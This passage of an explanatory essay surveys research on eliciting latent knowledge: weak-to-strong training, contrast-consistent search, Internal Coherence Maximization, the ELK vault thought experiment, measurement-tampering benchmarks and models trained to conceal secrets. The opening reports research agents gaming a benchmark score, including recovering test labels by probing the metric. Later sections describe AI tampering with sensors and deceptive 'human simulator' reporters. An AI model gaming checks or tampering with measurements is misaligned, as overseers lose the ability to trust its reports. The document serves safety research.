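But a high PGR doesn't always mean that the student used a latent concept. On math, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Some recovered test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had predicted none of these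 tricks, and those that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the harder test questions, so an ordinary test of generalization would not have exposed them. For this reason, the agents developed their methods on chat preferences, where the researchers had found fewer shortcuts.

### The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. (Anthropic's announcement calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, but several others had scored higher.) The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's margins between the two responses were too small to correct many labels, as in the example with a 52% chance.

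The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They measured only its preference for a single token, A or B, without having it generate reasoning first or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations. The alternative is that helpfulness, as the raters judged it, was not very salient to the model.

Prompting alone makes it hard to distinguish a concept that isn't salient from a single-token prompt that fails to elicit it. If a model shows a clear preference only after a long chain of reasoning, it has the concept but doesn't readily use it. Other methods could help separate the two explanations, because if the single-token prompt was at fault, another method should find the concept easily in the same model.

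Wen, Ankner and colleagues had already done something similar, using the pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used a version of their coherence method and no human labels. They then trained a reward model on Claude's labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with a reward model based on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

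This makes a failure of elicitation the more likely explanation, especially since chat was one of the assistant's strengths. Leakage is unlikely to explain that success, because the production data was not in the model's pretraining text. But the evidence is indirect. Another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, and it may share some of the base model's preferences. The comparisons also may not be the ones on which EM Posterior failed. If those failures were mostly on close calls, the weak margins could have correctly reflected that neither response was much better.

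Production scale alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Later in 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the best method it found closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. But that method used about 2,000 training examples built from templates or public datasets, so the result doesn't show whether weak labels would have worked.

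Developers can check the margins before training, without any correct labels. Weak margins would be a sign that a method like EM Posterior has little signal to use. Strong margins would be harder to interpret, because a model that confidently prefers the longer or more flattering response would also produce them. In that case, the method would replace correct labels with wrong ones.

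## Drawing out a concept without any labels

If the intended concept is salient enough, people should be able to find it with only a set of unlabeled questions and a short description of the task. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. It is the sharpest test of the salience premise, because a student that succeeds with weak labels may have learned part of the task from them. Without labels, a method can only return whatever concept the model applies most readily, which may not be the intended one.

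### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. (Collin Burns was also the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper.) Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
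2. Record the model's activations on both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term rewards consistency: the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could minimize the loss by answering 0.5 to everything. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers chose the end that gave higher accuracy, which takes a little labeled data.

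Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. It closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the probe, often using very few pairs of texts. A cruder method, which used the direction along which the differences between paired texts varied most, did almost as well (70.1%). Burns, Ye and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature of these models.

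### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Suppose h is 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A linear probe might not be able to compute such a property, and training might not find it. But if CCS finds truth, something other than the loss must be favoring truth over these other properties.

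The experiments suggest that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. In many runs, CCS instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy.

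In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have detected only whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matched the one in the answer. In another version, Alice correctly identified the topics of texts except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

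Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why prominence matters so much. They removed each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term, which encodes the logic of negation and was supposed to single out truth, contributes rather little. CCS is therefore a reasonable test of whether truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but it can't distinguish truth from another prominent difference.

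Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have a similar problem, even ones that used more of the logical structure of knowledge. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various people believe, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

The coherence method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), asks for more than logical consistency. It looks for a labeled dataset D with the highest score

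U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the labels' mutual predictability, a sum of log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions between labels. α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. Suppose the model gives each label the probability shown below after seeing the other three.

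| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label | 50·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

(The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.) Of the three consistent labelings, the correct one scores highest. The fully reversed labeling is just as logical, and only the model's understanding of "harmless" counts against it. But calling everything true scores best of all, because it is so predictable and the contradictions cost so little. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

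1. Give random labels to about eight examples and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, usually one logically related to those already labeled. It can be one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label the model considers most probable after seeing the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the pair and keep the one that scores best.
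5. Keep the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls, so the search accepts fewer bad changes as it goes on.

The base model then trains on the resulting labels. For long examples, Wen and colleagues used a version that fine-tunes the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest.

### Accuracy without labels

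The table compares Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on the dataset's labels. It also shows the best CCS probe where one was tested.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpful and harmless responses (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

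On Alpaca, where each example's label came from one human annotator, ICM did better than ordinary human supervision. Models also did better when trained on ICM's labels than on equally accurate labels with random errors, so ICM's mistakes are probably closer to the model's own concept than random mistakes are.

The gender task comes closest to the situation weak-to-strong methods are meant for. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators got 60% right on a test sample, compared with about 80% for ICM. So the model can make a judgment that people make badly, without learning it from their labels. But people understand what it means for a man to have written a post, and the bloggers had reported their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

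ICM also produced a reward model for training a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, and that assistant did as well on average as one trained with human labels. But when the reward models themselves were compared, with 5,000 training examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average than ICM's. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one based on Claude 4 Sonnet and human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's reward model was slightly more accurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their original announcement, that a Haiku assistant trained with ICM's reward model also beat its human-supervised counterpart.

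If stronger models needed labels less, we would expect ICM's advantage to grow as models get stronger, but here it disappeared. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform methods that use labels once models are broadly superhuman.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who really likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice. They asked Llama 70B only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

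This fails because the concept is not salient to the model, even though the model has it. A model of that size can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it has no reason to treat this as what makes a poem better. A few correct labels would probably have revealed the rule, as would asking the model which poem mentions the sun.

People may therefore be able to elicit even an unusual intended concept if they can describe it. This is harder when they use a familiar word for something new. Suppose developers want "safe" code to exclude a kind of harm that hardly anyone had written about when pretraining ended. A model asked to label code as safe or unsafe would apply the older meaning. Its labels could still be coherent, so a high score would not reveal the mismatch. This is why Wen and colleagues still want people to write down the principles a model should follow and check that it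 interprets them as intended.

When a description fits several concepts, the method may settle on one that nobody chose. A reader replicating the work of Wen and colleagues reported in a forum comment that, on a set of everyday moral dilemmas, the labels came to separate restraint and keeping to principles from assertive risk-taking for a moral end. This is only one informal test, but such a division could easily explain many of the answers without identifying which actions are right.

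### How much of ICM is necessary

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the parts of ICM separately in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In the simplest test, they put a few examples in the prompt and labeled each "True" or "False" at random. Although such labels contain no information about the correct answers, these prompts closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. The examples must have helped mostly by showing the model the kind of question and the format of the answer.

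The model then labeled some examples, and its labels, once made logically consistent, served as examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. The concepts in these benchmarks are apparently so salient that almost any sensible method finds them. That supports the salience premise for these tasks, but matching correct labels on them is therefore not a very demanding test.

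The study also found problems with the original results:

- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels. It forced answers that were all true, or all false, to receive the same label. If four answers name four different cities as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital, knowing that they share a label almost gives away that all are false. This probably inflated ICM's accuracy, although Wen and colleagues reported that removing the rule made results only moderately worse.
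- The prompts ended with an unnecessary space, which made Llama expect a number. Without it, prompting alone reached about 75% on the gender task, so most of the superhuman ability needed no special method.
- When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. They had confirmed the settings with ICM's authors. Other researchers they spoke to had similar trouble.

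More data also widened the gap between fine-tuning on correct labels and the unsupervised methods. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods improved less, usually not at all, and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do.

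### Sharpening what the model already favors

If nobody supplies labels, the information that makes these methods accurate has to come from pretraining. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) formalize this for a family of methods closely related to ICM. These methods favor sets of answers that are jointly probable under some prior. They prove that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available. This is plausible for the kinds of questions people write about, but even the best available prior could be poor for truths that nobody has written down or that most writers get wrong.

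When a model's prior is wrong, reinforcement learning without labels can reinforce the error. Some methods reward a model for being confident, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rewards all push a model toward what it already favors. If 60% of its attempts at a math problem give the answer 12, training makes it answer 12 nearly every time, whether or not 12 is right. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and how soon it fell depended mainly on the model's initial preferences. Training on small datasets avoided this decline.

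### Features more salient than truth

Ordinary benchmarks rarely contain a feature more salient than the correct answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that do. They tested prompting, CCS and other unsupervised probes on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1. They used repeated self-labeling instead of ICM, which takes much more compute.

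They also tested easy-to-hard training, which uses correct labels but only on questions that people can easily check. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's labeled number comparisons and applied it to the harder tasks.

In one dataset, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. Adding a statement to the prompt that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues attribute the differences to how salient each feature was, which is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately.

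The other datasets used rivals that occur naturally. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well. The prompts stated clearly what the researchers wanted, so describing an intention is not always enough to make it the most salient concept. (An 8B model may also not know whether many of the political statements are true, in which case part of the failure is one of existence.)

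The second challenge was imbalanced data. Developers looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code, but methods like CCS assume that about half of the answers are true. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. No method that used these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which trains a probe on number comparisons instead, reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

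The last challenge was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which should receive middling scores. They measured

relative confidence = ½·Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. The result is 50% if a method scores both kinds in the same way, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, repeated self-labeling ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

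### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would fix some of these failures. An unsupervised method finds salient concepts in the hard data, and labels on easy questions might exclude the irrelevant ones. The researchers trained probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. They also combined 128 or 256 unsupervised probes into ensembles, weighting each probe by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy task.

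This helped only in some cases. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations followed truth more than political leaning, but they still picked up toxicity in the online comments. No combination passed 0.75 on the unbalanced command data or 60% on relative confidence. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier fix for CCS, which normalizes clusters of similar activations separately to remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the math problems with the professor, and it made no appreciable difference.

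Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and weak labels could in principle help where unsupervised methods fail. Suppose a supervisor judges political statements with 70% accuracy and its mistakes are unrelated to the statements' political leaning. About 70% of its labels will match the truth and about 50% will match political leaning, so even these poor labels fit the truth better. But a supervisor's mistakes may follow the rival feature. If a supervisor always believes the professor, its labels will match the professor's opinion every time and the correct solution only half the time.

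## Eliciting latent knowledge: reporting the truth or what a human would say

A student can learn to predict the mistakes of a supervisor that always believes the professor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published two years before the weak-to-strong experiments, describes a harder version of this problem, in which the supervisors make no mistakes during training but the model may still learn to predict what they would say instead of reporting the truth.

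The report came from the Alignment Research Center. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it represents about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot see.

### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a high-security building that holds a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and devices. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but much of what the AI does is too complicated for them to follow.

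The AI uses a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries them out. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap or tampering, which would change the owners' minds if they knew about it.

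As a first remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and its attempts to tamper are obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they cannot judge.

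To work out what such a reporter might learn, the report supposes that the predictor and the owners each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that depend on one another with certain probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two reporters are then possible:

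- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of the person's categories they fall under.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

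| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | The diamond, and a strip of tape | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

In the first three cases people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are correct. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same training loss, and adding more cases like these won't separate them. The fourth case would separate them, but people would label it "yes", so adding it to the training data would reward the human simulator.

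Of the four premises, ELK assumes existence, because a failure counts only if the predictor clearly represents the right answer. Christiano and colleagues also set aside borderline questions, such as whether an object an AI built atom by atom is really a strawberry. The main remaining problem is selection. When the labels fit both reporters equally well, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily.

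### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

The direct translator may not be simpler than the simulator, even though it only has to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor. The simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions, but that model has a fixed size, while the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. Their imaginary predictor represents every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The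 human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows little as the objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program. It can also be faster, since the translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

A predictor of a world with people in it already needs a good model of how they behave. A reporter that simulates a human might reuse that model instead of learning about people from scratch. This worry applies especially to language models.

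None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would produce, and they consider it plausible at first sight that the simple strategy works. But they object that nothing in the strategy rules out the simulator.

Predictable errors in the labels favor the human simulator, because it can match them and the direct translator can't. The report therefore aims for labels with almost no errors. If the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, and if it takes a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this might be achievable. For example, developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, have an AI point out how people might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels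 that most influence the result.

Weak-to-strong training tolerates vastly more error. In the AlexNet experiment, the students' preference for the intended concept seems to have outweighed thousands of wrong labels. (As linear probes, those students may simply have been unable to learn AlexNet's mistakes, however, and a human simulator would have no such difficulty with people's.)

### The builder and the breaker

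The report develops its ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation makes no sense or that training would still produce the good reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, even if unlikely, and that the reporter's answer in it is plainly wrong.

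Better labels alone do not win the game. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. The operator might exploit one of a hundred possible software flaws when an observer would think to check only three others. A simulator of the observer would get this case wrong, so the label favors the direct translator. But the breaker can answer with a simulator of an ideally thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws and still misses an attack that relies on physics nobody knows. Help from AI makes the simulated person better informed, but the simulator still reports what that person would believe, even when it is false.

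The builder's other option is to penalize reporters for how they work. One such penalty falls on reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is there by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor that arranges its variables differently. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder therefore adds a penalty of roughly

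log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

The breaker responds with a human simulator that works with exactly one predictor, which earns it the best possible score. Before each answer, this reporter checks a random detail of the predictor against a stored description. If the check fails, it outputs nonsense, and otherwise it simulates a person. The check takes very little computation. Storing the description takes extra parameters, which would rule this reporter out if the predictor were complicated to describe. But a predictor that simulates atoms could be enormous and still have a short description, because the same few laws apply to every atom.

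The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to those it judged had overcome every counterexample published by then. Two proposals tried to repair the penalty on versatile reporters by also penalizing any reporter that a small change would make versatile. The center replied that the lock keeping a reporter from being versatile could be scrambled into the rest of the program, so that removing it would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

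A second penalty relies on the predictor computing the video last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that the diamond is gone, whereas a human simulator also needs the later computation of what the camera will show. The builder therefore penalizes the total computation behind each answer, including the part of the predictor's computation that the reporter depends on. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest ones.

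Here the breaker imagines a robber who first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it could still be stolen. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Several prize entries instead limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could read. These had a similar counterexample, because determining what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

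The second counterexample is more worrying because it can arise in ordinary planning. Someone who prepares a cover story before committing a crime, for example, decides what people will believe before deciding what will happen. The first counterexample, a simulator with a lock on it, seems contrived, and training would produce one only if developers used a penalty that rewards it.

### The worst case and the typical case

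A solution to ELK must produce a model that never gives an answer it clearly represents as worse than another, however training has shaped the model internally. It must also use only slightly more resources than training the model without it. The weak-to-strong approach that Burns and colleagues study depends instead on the true concept typically being salient enough for training on flawed labels to select it.

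One coherent counterexample is therefore enough to refute a proposed solution to ELK, but it is evidence against the weak-to-strong bet only if real models are likely to resemble it. A high PGR, even on a hundred tasks, would not solve ELK. ELK is narrower in one respect: it covers only plain questions whose answers the model already represents, while weak-to-strong experiments also include predicting raters' preferences and finding good chess moves.

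One argument for working on the worst case is that the typical case may change. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. There may be little warning, because a human simulator looks honest whenever people can check it. Christiano and colleagues also argue that working on the worst case is quick, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take.

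Defenders of weak-to-strong training can answer that the breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, not estimate how likely it is. Developers will train powerful models whether or not a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance that one is possible at about 50%. Experiments at least provide evidence about how real models generalize.

Another argument for optimism is that a model that is honest early in training will probably stay honest, because staying honest takes a smaller change than becoming a human simulator. Some prize entries built on this idea by proposing to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, with each reporter differing only slightly from the last. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might acquire a new way of making predictions, as when a predictor for the Game of Life begins to track moving objects as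 well as cells. The reporter would then need a large addition all at once, and the simplest addition might be one that simulates a person.

This last disagreement is partly empirical. Researchers could look for sudden changes in how a model represents the same facts during training, and check whether an existing probe needs a small adjustment or a replacement. Small adjustments throughout would support the optimists, though only for the range of capabilities tested.

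The two sides are closer in practice than their standards suggest. If they had to use a powerful AI with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. This requires only one reporter to be honest about each problem, which is also an assumption about the typical case.

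### Alice and Bob

Researchers can test the two reporters by training language models to answer falsely while still representing the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would label 23 + 14 = 47 as true.

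The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. A probe could fit Alice's answers by tracking what is true, like a direct translator, or by tracking what the model is about to output, much like a human simulator. These two kinds of probe agree on every prompt with Alice's name but differ on prompts with Bob's.

In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind of probe, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best probe closed about 75% of the gap between them. Without the jump in difficulty, it closed 89%. The share of the gap closed tended to be larger for more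 capable base models.

The layer mattered a great deal. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe was nearly as good on Alice's questions as the best one. More exactly, its AUROC had to exceed 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did, so if the best layer scored 0.90, a layer scoring 0.88 would qualify. This closely resembles the penalty on late computation in the ELK report, and it worked. (The researchers had already seen that middle layers generalized better, so the rule had some help from the results.)

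Contrast-consistent search rarely learned to track the model's output, which is encouraging, but it closed only 54% of the gap. Training it on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, lowered the figure to 15%, even though the ability to use unlabeled data was supposed to be the method's advantage.

The team also tried to detect Bob's errors without working out the right answers. For each question, they recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer and measured how far this pattern was from the usual one for Alice's easy questions. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did less well on three datasets where the model's answers for Bob and Alice differed little, which suggests that it was not merely detecting Bob's name.

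These results are good evidence that a model can keep representing the truth while it learns to give a different answer. A probe trained on correct answers could read the truth from the final layer almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). The results are weaker evidence that ordinary training would select the truth over a human simulator. The researchers had fine-tuned each model to give correct answers on Alice's prompts, which probably made the truth more salient. And to predict Bob's answer, the model has to combine his name with his rule, which it may well do late in the network. The experiment therefore doesn't test the robber's case, where what people will believe is determined first.

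### When every measurement says the diamond is safe

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond and the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and a "protector" and a "robber" take turns altering the list and the code around it. Three measurements then check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond".

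All three measurements can be wrong together. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints "Diamond". The robber then removes the real diamond. Here the measurements replace human judgment, so a model that predicts "all three measurements will be positive" corresponds to the human simulator.

The experiment had three stages:

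1. The researchers fine-tuned a small code model to predict the measurements. They had 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% had three positive measurements and no diamond.
2. They tried to turn this model into a detector of real diamonds, using the measurements but no correct answers for the untrusted programs.
3. They tested how often the detector scored a program with a real diamond above one in which all three measurements were wrong.

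The model had just learned to predict the measurements, so its activations were certain to contain the wrong concept in an accessible form. This makes the test harder in one respect than most weak-to-strong experiments. Roger and colleagues also built three other datasets with the same structure.

| Dataset | Measurements | What the detector should report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Whether the diamond is there | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
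| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What three audits would find | Whether the AI really made the money | One technique clearly best, but far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Three traits of the edited text | Whether the original met a condition | One technique better than the baselines, but well short of the ceiling |
| Computer programs | Test results | Whether the program is correct | Nothing better than the baselines |

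(The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the four techniques came to it on the vault programs.)

The best technique for the stories and the edited texts relied on failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements show a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably tampered with something. The researchers trained a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognize successful tampering. This uses structure that ordinary weak labels lack, since a single wrong label gives no sign that it is wrong. The technique also works only if failed attempts leave traces, and in the last two datasets they left no strong ones.

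The result for the stories bears most directly on the ELK report. Roger and colleagues trained a probe only on the trusted stories, using the activations of the model that predicted the audits. This is essentially the report's first strategy, in which a reporter learns from cases that people can judge. The probe's AUROC was significantly below 0.5, meaning that it tended to rate successful fraud above real profit. The activations did contain the information needed to tell the two apart, since another probe trained on correct answers was almost perfect. The first probe failed to select the intended concept even though its training labels were flawless.

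This result, however, comes from only one dataset and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On the computer programs, the models predicted even the test results poorly, so they may not have represented whether a program was correct. The researchers also wrote or generated the tampering themselves. An AI rewarded in training for avoiding detection might tamper in ways these techniques miss.

### Secrets that researchers planted

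More recent experiments study models that conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), also by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, studies three families of models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue it, which requires no access to its activations.

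The success of such a simple trick shows that training a model to deny something doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge or even hide it very well. But the trick does little to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A continuation is still the model's own text, and on a question that people would get wrong, the most natural continuation might be their wrong answer. In these experiments the researchers already knew the secret, so they could recognize it when the model revealed it.

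*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model represents, instead of using a separate probe or decoder. This may give the reporter better access to the model's knowledge, but it also gives the reporter everything the model has learned about people, which a human simulator needs to predict what a human would say.

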